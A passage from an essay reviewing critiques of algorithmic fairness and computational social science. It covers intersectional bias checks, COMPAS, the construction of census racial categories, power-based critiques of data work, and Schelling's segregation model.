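|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
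| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White men | 1,000 | 390 | 39% |

The hiring rate is exactly 40% for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men, so separate checks by race and by sex would show no disparity.

Computer scientists have responded with methods that check many combinations of attributes. Hoffmann calls this an improvement, but thinks Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality was about how institutions create and rank social categories, which no list of combinations explains. *Unfairness in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2022) similarly warns that ever finer combinations draw attention away from structural analysis. Researchers may spend less time on structural analysis as a result, but a check on combinations would find the 30% in the table, and whoever finds it can still ask how the employer recruits.

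Hoffmann adds that researchers who look only for disadvantage never examine how other people gained their advantages. Equal false positive rates also do not mean equal consequences, since a wrongly flagged person with money and free time can contest the decision more easily than someone without them.

The remaining weakness of fairness research is its narrow idea of what people can lose, which mostly covers rights, opportunities and resources. A building without a ramp excludes wheelchair users through its design, no matter what people distribute inside it. Safiya Noble found that Google returned degrading results for the search "black girls", though these results denied nobody a loan or a job. Hoffmann concludes that algorithms help to produce social meanings as well as decisions.

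Hoffmann discusses only the United States, says that these limits are not impossible to overcome, and accepts that better access to rights and resources can help oppressed people. Hoffmann's later article, *Terms of Inclusion* (2020), is more critical of how companies use the language of reform. It argues that promises of inclusion let a technology's promoters apologise and vow to do better without endangering the technology's commercial prospects.

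### Fair shares and unjust structures

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related complaint from political philosophy. Most fairness metrics draw on ideals of *distributive justice*, which concern who should get how much of what. Kasirzadeh turns to the feminist political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who objected that people who think about justice this way tend to take for granted who makes the decisions, how a society divides its work, and whose way of living counts as normal.

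Young's best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the owner is selling the building. She needs a car to get to work from the places she can afford, and after paying for it she has too little left for the deposit on a new flat. The landlords, the employer and the car dealer may all treat her correctly, and she still faces homelessness. Even if every landlord in the city screened tenants with an algorithm that had equal error rates across race and sex, she would still be unable to afford the deposit.

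Kasirzadeh concludes that algorithmic fairness does not currently cover this kind of injustice and that researchers should widen its scope. Naudts (2024) also builds on Young, proposing institutions through which people in a digital society could express their needs and have others take them seriously.

Some of the widening is possible without giving up distributive justice. Hinsch's *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* adds two requirements for procedures that select people: the burden on each individual must be proportionate, and the procedure must fit with a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society. A court that placed people under close supervision for missing one hearing could fail the first requirement even if it treated every group alike. The second would let someone object to a procedure because of inequalities outside it, but it would not settle who should run the procedure,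 which was a large part of Young's concern.

### Who holds the power

In *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, a chapter of *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein use two maps of Detroit to examine power. In 1939, the city's Board of Commerce and a federal loan bank board published a map that shaded neighbourhoods by lending risk. Every Black neighbourhood was red, and banks denied home loans there. In 1971, a group of Black young adults and white academic geographers led by the organiser Gwendolyn Warren mapped the places where white commuters had run over and killed Black children. Six had died at one street corner in six months. Nobody kept detailed public records of the deaths, so Warren used political contacts to get information from the police.

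Both groups used ordinary map-making techniques, but the maps differed in who made them and for whom. On the same basis, D'Ignazio and Klein propose six pairs of concepts for data work. They say the first concept in each pair secures power, because it locates the problem in individuals or technical systems, while the second challenges power. The last column below applies the pairs to the study of missed hearings.

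| Secures power | Challenges power | What the research team would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Justice | Look at how the court treats defendants, as well as how the study does |
| Bias | Oppression | Look for causes in policing, wages and housing |
| Fairness | Equity | Take account of who had a stable address to begin with |
| Accountability | Co-liberation | Work with defendants on changes that would benefit everyone |
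| Transparency | Reflexivity | Examine its own position, as well as publishing its code |
| Understanding algorithms | Understanding history, culture and context | Find out how the court came to run its hearings this way |

The choice between fairness and equity is probably the most contentious. For D'Ignazio and Klein, equality starts from the present, so people who are ahead stay ahead, while equity takes past exclusion into account. They cite Sasha Costanza-Chock, who suggests that a fair entering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology might be 90% women and people of colour. Many people who support bias checks would reject this, and D'Ignazio and Klein say openly that it is political.

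"Secures power" is a strong phrase, and they qualify it. They think technical fixes are sometimes necessary and that the concepts in the first column are inadequate only on their own. They also praise ProPublica's study of COMPAS, which was a bias check, for challenging power, and note that it prompted a New York City council member to propose a bill on the city's algorithms. The same measurement can evidently belong in either column, depending on how people use it.

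In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) tries to identify who has this power, using three categories from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. *Economic power* comes from control of resources, *state power* from making and enforcing rules, and *social power* from the ability to mobilise people to cooperate voluntarily. In Wright's ideal society, social power would direct the other two. Balch thinks economic power now dominates the research, development and use of algorithms. Large technology companies own the best hardware, hire many of the researchers, and lobby governments. Even volunteers who write free software usually depend on libraries that Meta, Google or Nvidia maintains or funds.

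Balch uses the term *algorithmic reformism* for the practice of adjusting an algorithm without addressing the problem it is supposed to solve. The paper's example is a research team that wants to distribute food from a food bank. Its first algorithm reaches the most people by giving everyone the minimum and the last person all the rest. The team then makes the algorithm fair by dividing the food equitably, explaining each amount, and letting people dispute theirs. Next, the researchers could involve the people who use the food bank and find out whether an algorithm reduces undernutrition better than other ways of distributing food. They could go further and study why these people are short of food and what would have to change.

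Each of these questions is worth asking, and the fair algorithm is clearly better for the people in the queue than the first one. Balch agrees that such reforms matter and thinks they work best when combined with deeper changes. The account of who dominates whom is less secure, because Balch supports it with diagrams and examples but has no way to measure one kind of power against another. The claim that all efforts to improve algorithms have "arguably failed" goes too far.

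### What the critics share

Weinberg sorts the 58 critiques into nine themes, and they overlap most on what fairness researchers take as given. One theme is Selbst and colleagues' complaint about abstraction. Another is how people formulate problems, which includes Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe's objection that the usual fairness measures accept the goal of whoever owns the algorithm. A college that offers many small scholarships to attract wealthy students could distribute them evenly by race without considering whether poorer applicants needed the money more. Similarly, a pretrial tool may leave a judge to choose between release, bail and detention when some defendants would do better with a service that helps them get to court.

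Critics also object that researchers treat racial categories as fixed attributes, that companies use fairness work to avoid regulation, and that affected people have no part in design. They differ more over remedies. Some want better causal models or more public participation, and others want to end pretrial detention.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Weinberg included only works that present themselves as critiques of technical fairness methods, so the survey cannot show how widely researchers share those views. The critics also use one another's work. The survey draws on Hoffmann and on Selbst and colleagues, and Balch later cites Hoffmann and Kasirzadeh.

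### COMPAS without a racial disparity

Narayanan once considered the fairness community an intellectual home, but describes the five years he spent co-writing its textbook as an exercise in disillusionment. His resulting argument begins with an imaginary investigation of COMPAS that finds no racial disparity, say because the tool wrongly flags 30% of both Black and white defendants who do not reoffend. This finding would remove one objection, that the tool treats defendants unequally.

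Two other kinds of objection would remain. The first concerns what the state owes any defendant. Detaining people for what they might do arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and it may shift criminal justice from rehabilitation towards keeping people locked up. The second concerns effects beyond the defendants, such as those on neighbourhoods that already have many residents in jail or on the prospects for deeper reform.

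None of this shows that pretrial detention is wrong. A supporter could accept the thought experiment and answer the remaining objections by pointing to crimes that detention prevents. But the supporter would have to make that argument, and equal error rates would not help. Narayanan complains that research, journalism and advocacy concentrated on the comparison between defendants when they could equally have raised the other objections.

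Why did they? Narayanan thinks different groups had different reasons:

- Computer scientists and statisticians got clean mathematical problems that they could solve without studying courts or employers.
- Legal scholars got new puzzles under existing antidiscrimination law, and businesses already had a reason to avoid being sued under it.
- Journalists could explain discrimination to the public more easily than they could explain a missing right of appeal.
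- Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality gained new attention for old problems, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions.
- Reformers hoped to make progress on redistribution through technical standards, without another partisan fight.
- Companies found fairness less threatening than systemic reform, and could recast it as "responsible AI".

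This is an insider's account, and Narayanan admits that it generalizes broadly. One advantage is that it can hold even if nobody was dishonest. A civil rights lawyer and a software vendor could support the same bias check for different reasons.

The least realistic hope was that fairness work could avoid politics. Someone has to decide how far to adjust a system, and Narayanan recalls Solon Barocas's warning in 2017 that the public might see many fairness efforts as affirmative action in disguise. Kim disputes part of this in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. Kim argues that developers make many choices in building a model, so there is no single correct algorithm from which any concern for groups is a departure, though people tend to imagine one. Removing a feature that causes bias is therefore often ordinary non-discrimination. This reply works well for arbitrary obstacles, but it helps less when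 people disagree about how much inequality a company has to correct. In 2016, journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery covered more than twice as large a share of white residents as of Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen where to offer the service by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but thinks people have to decide through democratic politics how much of the country's history Amazon should make up for.

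In other cases the main problem was that people could not challenge a decision. Dutch authorities used an automated system to help accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Equal error rates would have done little to help a family that could not appeal. Narayanan wants researchers to study the whole organisation that makes decisions, including its goals, staff and appeal procedures, and to ask how it should work.

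### Harms that fairness work has corrected

Narayanan lists several successes of fairness work. Facebook changed how it delivered advertisements. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening CVs after finding it biased against women. Police in Durham, England, changed a risk tool because it might flag too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits the fairness community with the persistent public pressure behind such changes, but finds only a few cases in which discrimination was the main problem and someone adequately fixed it.

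Technical improvements can also have large effects. In a 2018 simulation, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors estimated that algorithmic predictions could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Kentucky's experience suggests that courts might never achieve this. But if they achieved half of it, a critic who had opposed the tool in the hope of abolishing cash bail would have to justify the additional jailing in the meantime.

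Critics reply that incremental improvements delay or prevent deeper reform. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage" in cases where the algorithm itself distracts from a broken institution, and thinks that companies selling hiring software have used bias audits to improve their image. Many scholars assert or imply that small fixes hold up reform in this way, but Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test.

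It is hard to test whether fairness measures help keep unjust institutions in place. A researcher could check whether counties that adopted a fairer risk tool later ended cash bail more or less often than counties that did not. But counties that are keen on reform may adopt such tools first, which would make the tools seem to promote reform. Counties under pressure to end cash bail might also adopt them to relieve that pressure, which would make the tools seem to hinder it. Reform can also take decades. Individual cases, such as the housing money that followed Los Angeles's ranking scheme, show that a technical fix does not always block reform, but they cannot show what usually happens. There is good support for the claim that fairness measures miss important injustices, but for now the idea that they protect those injustices is mostly a plausible suspicion.

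### Research that decides nothing

Most of these critics had in mind systems that make decisions about people, and Narayanan explicitly limits the argument to such systems. Balch includes research in the definition of what needs changing, but including it does not show that research causes harm. Many social studies are not used to make decisions about anyone. A sociologist can use phone records to see whether friendships cross class lines without deciding what happens to the callers, and the households in Schelling's simulation are not real people whose rights could be violated. The argument applies to research only if a study affects the world in some way other than through such decisions.

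A study can most directly help keep an unjust institution in place when the institution uses its findings. The team that studied missed hearings recommended closer supervision, which a court could adopt the next day. Weinberg discusses a real example, a 2016 study of stop-and-frisk searches in New York by Sharad Goel and colleagues. They found that the policy was racially discriminatory and that many stops lacked reasonable suspicion. They also proposed simple rules to direct officers to stops likely to turn up weapons, and suggested that this might reduce public resentment. Weinberg objects that they said too little about policing as an institution, including how it treats poverty as crime, and that their proposal could improve the police's image while changing little else.

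This criticism has force because Goel and colleagues proposed the use themselves, but it also seems a little ungenerous, since the same study gave opponents of stop-and-frisk evidence that many searches were unjustified. The argument applies strongly to studies that recommend an intervention or publish a model for predicting what individuals will do. A researcher who publishes such a model should expect someone to fall into the portability trap again by using it in a setting it was not designed for. The argument is weak where nobody can name a likely user, as with most work on abstract simulations.

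The criticism can also apply to a study's choice of questions. Every study makes that choice, so even purely descriptive work can be criticized this way. That breadth is also a problem, because every study leaves something out and no team is at fault merely for studying defendants instead of courts. The criticism is strong when the omission changes the answer. If half of the missed hearings followed a notice sent to the wrong address, a team that looked only at defendants would have misunderstood why people missed them, and even a reader with no interest in social justice should want the analysis redone.

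The argument can also be a strong criticism of a whole field, if researchers keep studying the people whom institutions manage and seldom study the institutions. Funding may contribute to this pattern. A programme of the US National Science Foundation and Amazon funded Weinberg's own survey, and the programme's call for proposals assumed that society should adopt AI widely. Weinberg criticised that assumption in the survey, so the funding did not determine the conclusion.

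Quantitative researchers can ask the larger questions. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Someone could dispute the method, since respondents may misjudge what jail is like. But the study tests the purpose of the tool, which the COMPAS dispute mostly did not address.

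The last way a study can do harm is through the authority people give to its descriptions. Hoffmann's point about social meaning suggests that this might happen even if no official ever used the study. D'Ignazio and Klein describe a more specific form of this harm, *deficit narratives*, which reduce a group to its problems. They cite research on how settler governments' statistics portrayed Indigenous peoples mainly through difference and dysfunction. They also think much reporting on deaths among Black mothers presents Black women only as victims and leaves out those who have worked on the problem for decades. Well-meaning researchers can contribute to deficit narratives by publishing only figures about harm, even if the figures are accurate.

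This route applies to more research than the others, but the evidence for it is thinner. The lending map of Detroit caused harm when banks acted on it, so it is a case of later use. To show that deficit narratives cause harm, a critic would need evidence that readers thought less of the group afterward, or that officials treated it differently. D'Ignazio and Klein give examples of the narratives but don't measure their effects. The authority of a description can also help the people it describes. People in Warren's part of Detroit already knew that drivers were killing their children, and they made the 1971 map because officials were more likely to believe a map.

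## The argument that data categories reflect power

Warren's group had to find the deaths before it could draw its map, because nobody kept detailed public records of them. Critical scholars argue that every social dataset reflects similar decisions about whom to count, what to ask and which answers to allow, usually made by people working for a government or a company. A later bias check compares the groups already in the data. It can show that a model makes more mistakes about one group, but not that officials should have drawn the groups differently or that they left one out.

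### Hu's Critical Data Theory

Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, presented this argument to computational social scientists in a keynote at their international conference in 2021. Hu's *Critical Data Theory*, the article that followed in 2024, bases the argument on two older traditions in legal scholarship.

Critical legal studies began in the 1970s among academics who doubted that law is neutral. A judge may apply the same eviction rules to every tenant, but landlords may have had more say than tenants in writing those rules.

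*Critical race theory* grew out of this work and out of civil rights scholarship. Critical race theorists argue that lawmakers and judges help to create racial categories, which people then mistake for facts of nature. An American law of 1790, for example, let only "free white" immigrants become citizens, so courts had to decide who was white. Hanna, Denton and colleagues note in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) that before 1952 people could use Iranians as an example both for and against someone's claim to be white. Critical race theorists also hold that privilege can survive under laws that promise equality. They often argue this through stories told by people whom those laws have failed.

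Hu extends this reasoning to digital data. Governments increasingly act on what Hu calls a digital avatar, a profile assembled from a person's records and online traces. Someone has to decide which profiles look suspicious, and Hu argues that the data of immigrants and racial and religious minorities more often seem anomalous. Suppose two agencies transliterate a woman's Arabic name differently. A matching program might flag the mismatch without using any information about her race. Officials could truthfully say that the program ignores race, much as one congressman praised E-Verify, a database for checking whether people may work in the United States, as "race-neutral". Discrimination law might not help her, because it protects classes of people and the program singled out suspicious data.

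Hu also cites the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, who thinks people can worry about racial disparities without challenging the racial hierarchies built into the law. An agency could adjust its matching program to flag every group equally often and still not have to justify keeping files on everyone.

The article sets out a programme more than it reports findings, and it hardly mentions social research. Hu says the theory is not about race and leaves open whether critical race theory is the best model for it. Hu applies the theory most fully to judges who mention George Orwell's *1984* in rulings on surveillance, and takes these mentions as a sign that existing law gives judges no better way to describe the danger.

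### From surveillance to social research

In *Critical computational social science* (2024), Sarah Shugars, a communication scholar at Rutgers University, points out that states once did most of the sorting of people into categories, and that companies and individual researchers now do much of it too. Shugars concludes from Hu's work that the challenges of big data go beyond writing standards for AI ethics or dealing with algorithmic discrimination. Such work reduces harm, but it can leave out why anyone is collecting the data and who benefits. Shugars calls statistical methods that correct for bias an important "band-aid".

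Correcting a model for bias might leave the categories in its data unexamined. In the study of missed hearings, the court's files might say "failed to appear" both for a defendant who fled and for one whose notice went to an old address. A model could predict that label with equal error rates across racial groups and so pass a bias check. The check would not test the label itself, although the court chose to use it for two very different events.

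Biased output can also be good evidence. If a language model associates some jobs with men and others with women, a researcher can use those associations to study the assumptions in the text it learned from. According to Shugars, the serious problems start when someone mistakes the associations for the natural order and builds them into a search engine or a system for classifying people.

Shugars wants the definition of computational social science to include critical theory. In practice, this mostly means asking more questions. A researcher who breaks results down by race or gender should ask why the study uses these categories, whether others are available, what happens to people who fit several categories or none, and whether the write-up presents the categories as natural or as a convenient simplification.

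### Four censuses

These questions arise in the history of the US census. Suppose that after each of four censuses, a researcher tested whether a model for predicting who would die within ten years had equal error rates across the census's racial groups.

The 1790 census had three categories: free white people, all other free persons, and slaves. It counted enslaved people separately because the Constitution counted each of them as three-fifths of a person when it divided seats in the House of Representatives and taxes among the states. A fairness test that compared a model's accuracy across these categories could have shown that the model made more mistakes about enslaved people than about free white people. A model that was equally accurate for free and enslaved people would have passed. The test could not have measured the model's accuracy for free Black people separately, because the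 census grouped them with everyone else among the "other free persons".

By 1890 there were eight categories, four of them for degrees of Black ancestry. According to the instructions reproduced in Access Genealogy's *Native American Census Rules*, census takers were to write "black" for people with at least three-quarters "black blood", "mulatto" for three-eighths to five-eighths, "quadroon" for one-quarter, and "octoroon" for one-eighth or any trace. According to Shugars, census takers decided by looking. Nobody can see an eighth of a person's ancestry, so they had to guess. The test could have precisely compared the model's errors for people recorded as quadroons and octoroons, but it would have missed the census takers' wrong guesses, because those guesses defined the groups.

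Guesses like these can hide a disparity. Imagined groups of 1,000 people who would call themselves Black and 1,000 who would call themselves white show how. None of them will die within ten years, but the model wrongly flags 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. If census takers put 300 people from each group in the other column, regardless of whom the model flags, the "Black" column has 210 + 30 = 240 wrong flags and the "white" column has 70 + 90 = 160. The researcher would report a gap of 8 percentage points, when the gap between the groups as they saw themselves was 20.

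From 1960, people could choose their own race on the census instead of having census takers judge it, though someone with one Black and one white parent still had to pick one. Their own answers were the right measure if self-identification was what mattered. But if a model failed because doctors gave worse care to patients who looked Black to them, the census takers' impressions might have been the better measure. The new question also made it harder to compare decades, since a change in error rates after 1950 might come from the model or from the way race was recorded.

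The US census first let people choose more than one race in 2000. A researcher could then calculate a separate error rate for those who did, count them in every group they chose, or leave them out, and each method might give a different result. If only 20 such people in a study survive the decade, wrongly flagging one of them changes their false positive rate by five percentage points, which makes it tempting to leave them out. Pew Research Center's *Counting Race* (2025) explains that the federal government still defines the options. When Shugars wrote, people of Middle Eastern and North African origin legally counted as white, so a model's mistakes about them would have been hidden in the white average. A 2024 revision of the federal standards added a category for them.

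Some countries lack the census data needed to run a fairness test. According to Shugars, more than a third of countries collect no information on race, ethnicity or national origin in their censuses.

This history supports the claim that equal error rates cannot justify a researcher's choice of groups to compare, but it also shows that statistics can help change those groups. Hanna and colleagues trace the move to self-identification partly to the civil rights movement and partly to the discovery that the 1950 census had badly undercounted people who were not white. Checks for representativeness are meant to find undercounts like this. The old categories were good enough to reveal the problem, although changing how the census assigned people to them also took political pressure.

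### Black women at General Motors

People can also disagree about which combinations of categories count. In 1976 a federal court ruled against five Black women who had sued General Motors for discrimination. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, although it had hired white women and Black men. It later laid off workers by seniority, which Black women had had less time to build up. The court would not treat Black women as a separate group. Because the company had hired both women and Black people, it did not seem to discriminate by sex or by race.

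Crenshaw developed the idea of intersectionality from this case and others. According to Shugars, Crenshaw argued that the law treated race and gender as "mutually exclusive categories of experience and analysis". Separate checks by race and by sex do the same. The company presumably knew its workers' race and sex, so anyone with its records could have counted the Black women, but the plaintiffs had no court that would accept the count as relevant.

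A combined category would not have settled the case by itself. If the company dismissed everyone hired after a certain date, comparing workers with the same seniority would show no difference between Black women and anyone else, while a comparison that ignored seniority might show a large one. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding whether seniority is a fair basis for layoffs at a company that had once kept Black women from earning it.

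### Race as a column in a table

Hanna and colleagues find a similar problem throughout fairness research. Researchers usually treat race as a fixed attribute of an individual, recorded as one of a handful of values. Hanna and colleagues see race as a relation that institutions help to create when they sort people and treat them differently. A researcher who forgets this may attribute a difference in outcomes to the people themselves instead of to how others have treated them. Formulas for group fairness add to the problem because they treat groups as interchangeable and leave out the hierarchy between them.

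The racial labels in the COMPAS data are of unknown origin. Broward County's records class defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or other, but ProPublica's Jeff Larson told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned these labels. Some police forces ask people their race, some copy state records, and some rely on an officer's impression. The sociologist Pamela Oliver found that one person's recorded race can change between records within a single Wisconsin jurisdiction. ProPublica's false positive rates, 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, depend on the county's labels. If clerks had mislabelled defendants at random, the real gap would be wider than the published gap.

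Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme from the sociologist Wendy Roth, which separates several things that "race" can mean:

| Meaning of "race" | How a researcher might measure it | What it may help to study |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
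| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair or facial features | Discrimination, residential segregation |

How a study measures race can change its results. Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race in research on American inequality, and each gave different results. Saperstein and Penner found that people who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to describe themselves with a lower-status racial label. So in a study of reoffending, a defendant's recorded race might partly result from earlier contact with the courts.

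Hanna and colleagues still want researchers to measure race, because it affects people's lives even though societies invented it. They reject a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to replace racial labels with groups that an algorithm finds in patterns of segregation, partly because readers would take the new groups for races anyway. They would rather have researchers explain their categories, collect more than one measure where possible, and study racism as well as race. One of their examples is a survey by Rashida Richardson and co-authors of 13 American jurisdictions that used or developed predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems took in data that police had produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, a problem that could be seen without comparing error rates by race.

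### How far better measurement can go

A careful statistician could accept much of this advice without any theory of power. *Measuring algorithmically infused societies* (Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2021) treats part of the problem as one of *construct validity*, or whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Arrests, for example, are a poor measure of crime. Wagner and colleagues want researchers to define the concept, write down the assumptions that connect it to the data, and test rival measures against each other. Earlier studies, for instance, compared people's reports of their phone use with better records and found that the reports were often wrong.

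Validity is harder to establish when algorithms affect the behaviour under study. Sociologists call people's tendency to befriend others like themselves *homophily*. On a social network, some of that pattern may come from software that recommends similar people, so a researcher who counts friendships could mistake the effect of the recommendations for the users' own preferences. Measurement can also change the behaviour being measured. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may turn out wrong because it sends drivers elsewhere.

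Wagner and colleagues give researchers more definite tasks than Shugars does, but they also think validity is not enough. Researchers can learn little from measures of fit, predictive accuracy and validity about what will happen when people use the results. A government register of everyone's religion, for example, would be more dangerous if it contained no mistakes. Wagner and colleagues therefore ask who decides what to measure and who gets access, and they want the people most at risk to take part in those decisions. They say some measurements should not be made at all, though refusing to measure can also hide a group's problems.

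The 1890 census shows a limit of construct validity as a standard. If "octoroon" means a person with one-eighth Black ancestry, family records would measure it better than a census taker's glance. A census based on those records would have greater construct validity, but it would also better serve the idea that any trace of Black ancestry should set a person apart. Wagner and colleagues' questions about who decides would apply here, but a researcher testing only for validity would not need to ask them.

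### Is all measurement arbitrary?

If data always reflect power, it is hard to see why anyone should believe the critics' own numbers. Hu cites federal figures that put the 2021 imprisonment rate at 1,186 per 100,000 Black adults and 222 per 100,000 white adults. These figures use official racial categories, and they matter to Hu's argument because they convey something true about prisons.

Shugars expects this objection and replies by adapting the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Data can be imperfect and shaped by power but still be useful. The census supports this. American leaders used its racial data to advance discriminatory policies for more than 150 years, according to Census Counts' *Race and Ethnicity in the 2020 Census*. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials used the same kind of data to plan desegregation.

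Usefulness is too weak a standard on its own, however, since the banks in Detroit presumably found the lending map useful. Census data helped desegregate schools because they were roughly right about where Black and white families lived. Legislators may draw a county's borders for bad reasons, but the number of people inside them is still a matter of fact. Racial categories are vaguer, and people can move between them, but a count can still be more or less accurate. Shugars's reply depends on this point, which is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that data are "never objective". Hanna and colleagues make a more defensible claim, that a category can be a social invention and still be real, and that people could have invented a different one.

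The objection therefore defeats the strongest version of the argument but not the more modest one. It also exposes a practical weakness. Shugars deliberately offers no procedure for correcting the influence of power, arguing that power keeps changing its form. Two researchers could ask all of Shugars's questions, choose different categories, and have no agreed way to tell whose choice was better. And if every category reflects power, readers learn very little from being told that the categories in a particular dataset do.

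A critic can avoid this by proposing another reasonable classification and showing what changes. Howell and Emerson did so for race and inequality, and a researcher could do it for the missed hearings by separating defendants who fled from those who never got the notice. If the finding changes, the original categories obscured something. If it doesn't, the critic may still object to how officials use the categories but has given no reason to doubt the finding.

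## The argument that the field serves companies and states by treating society as a physical system

A critic who finds nothing wrong with a study's categories or results can still ask whom the study helps. Törnberg and Uitermark (2021) argue in *For a heterodox computational social science* that the field as a whole helps technology companies and governments manage people. They say it does this partly by describing society as a physical system, like a flock of birds or an ant colony, that an outsider can model and adjust. This way of describing society is a recent version of *social physics*, the attempt to explain society by general laws or models like those of the natural sciences.

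### From a platform's design to a researcher's finding

Their argument begins with how platforms make data. Twitter's retweet, for example, started as users' informal habit of passing on one another's messages. The company then added a button for it, and messages began to spread quickly through the network. A researcher who later downloads the records may find that messages spread like infections and conclude that this is a fact about human beings. But the pattern also depends on the button, which the company could have redesigned or removed.

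Törnberg and Uitermark think all platform data are like this to some degree. Users choose among options that the company designs so that it can record and analyse their choices. They draw on writers who describe *digital capitalism*, an economic order in which companies profit by collecting data on behaviour and using it to predict and steer people. These writers see social life on a platform as almost incidental to data collection.

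Computational social scientists have tended to treat the same data as natural traces of social life. Some also say that surveys forced people into rows and columns, and that digital data finally show society as it is, a web of interactions. Törnberg and Uitermark reply that platforms store social life as a web because that format suits the platforms' own analysis. A network that a researcher finds in a company's data therefore partly reflects how the company stores it.

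In *The limits of computation* (2018), Törnberg and Törnberg doubted that researchers could correct for the platform's influence as a bias, because people act with the technology in mind and no separate, natural behaviour lies underneath. They accepted that this does not make the regularities researchers find false. Some computational social scientists see the problem too, and Wagner and colleagues made a similar point about software that recommends friends.

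The argument also holds that companies gain methods and trained staff from the field, many of whose leading scholars have worked for firms such as Microsoft or Google. Companies gain legitimacy too. The value of data depends partly on people believing that data can predict behaviour, so an impressive academic paper can raise that value even if no company ever uses its method. Governments also benefit. Police forces, for example, have applied techniques for analysing consumers to predicting crime.

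Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that more detailed ethics guidelines cannot settle the problem. Suppose a team studies which users of a platform influence what their friends buy. Everyone has consented, the records are anonymous, and the model is equally accurate for every group. The platform then uses the published method to sell more effective advertising. The team has broken no rule on privacy, consent or bias, but it has helped the company steer people. Törnberg and Uitermark would want the team to answer the question "which side are you on?", which they borrow from two other scholars.

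The example shows that the guidelines are incomplete, but not that the team did wrong. A health charity could use the same method to find people who might persuade their friends to get vaccinated. Törnberg and Uitermark go too far when they say that discrimination "inevitably" follows once companies and governments sort people by things like credit scores and health risks. A clinic, for example, may sort patients by health risk to treat the sickest first.

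### The comparison with economics

Törnberg and Uitermark compare the field to neoclassical economics, which explains prices and output mainly by the choices of people and firms acting in their own interest. They think neoclassical economics gave tools and scientific respectability to neoliberalism, the political programme of extending markets, and that computational social science now does the same for digital capitalism.

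Törnberg and Uitermark do not claim that the two kinds of capitalism are the same. They also say that elites picked the ideas that suited them from each science. In their account, the elites of digital capitalism take from computational social science the idea of self-organisation, in which order emerges from many small interactions with nobody in charge. A platform company might like this idea because, if an angry post reaches ten million people, it can say that users spread the post and leave out that its own software selected what they saw.

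The comparison can also count against the critics, because economists use neoclassical theory to argue for taxes on pollution and against monopolies. People can use the same theory to support opposing political programmes. Törnberg and Uitermark seem to agree about methods, since they want a "heterodox" version of the field that keeps its methods but has different aims.

Törnberg and Uitermark also limit their criticism to what they call a "dominant subcurrent" of the field. To show that it is dominant, they mostly cite textbooks, manifestos and statements by well-known researchers, such as the hope, expressed in the 2012 manifesto, of uncovering the laws of society. People write manifestos to attract attention, so manifestos are better evidence of the field's ambitions than of its average paper. A count of how many published studies claim to have found general laws would be more convincing,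 but they do not offer one.

### Schelling's stars and zeros

The standard fairness checks don't apply to Schelling's model of housing, because its population is invented. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) starts with 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each symbol stands for a person, whose neighbours are the four nearest people on either side. Everyone wants at least four of these eight neighbours to be of their own kind. People near the ends have fewer neighbours, and want half of them to be of their own kind. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets the demand, and the others shift along to make room.

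At the start, 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. The first to move was a star near the left end, who passed six people to reach a spot with two stars among the four neighbours on each side. After a move like this, stars in the old neighbourhood have one fewer neighbour of their own kind, and zeros in the new one may have one more star near them. Some people who were content therefore become dissatisfied and move too.

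After two rounds everyone was content, and the line consisted of six blocks of 6 to 16 people, each all of one kind. On average, 81.5% of a person's neighbours were of the same kind, although nobody had asked for more than half. Thirty people had no neighbours of the other kind at all. Everyone could have had what they wanted with much less separation. If stars and zeros had alternated, each person away from the ends would have had four like neighbours out of eight.

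Schelling got much the same result on a board of 208 squares with 138 counters, which were either stars or zeros. Each counter stood for a person, and its neighbours were the counters on the eight surrounding squares. Everyone again wanted at least half of their neighbours to be of their own kind. The average share of like neighbours rose from 46% to about 80% for stars and from 53% to about 83% for zeros.

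Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, object that treating segregation this way conceals the politics of race, property and state power that produce segregated cities. A serious study, they say, would have to explain why there are two groups and why they have these preferences, both of which the model takes for granted. An online note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model "extremely beautiful" but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began. In Detroit, banks refused home loans in Black neighbourhoods, whereas nobody in Schelling's line model needs a loan or can be refused a house.

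Schelling was the first to raise much of this criticism. He named two processes that his article leaves out, organised discrimination and the sorting of people by income, and allowed that both may matter more than individual choice. He argued only that "even third place deserves attention" when the subject is as important as racial segregation. This is the usual defence of a simple model, which isolates one mechanism to show what it does alone, as a physicist might study a ball falling without air resistance. Törnberg and Uitermark accept the model as a thought experiment that forms a small part of a wider study.

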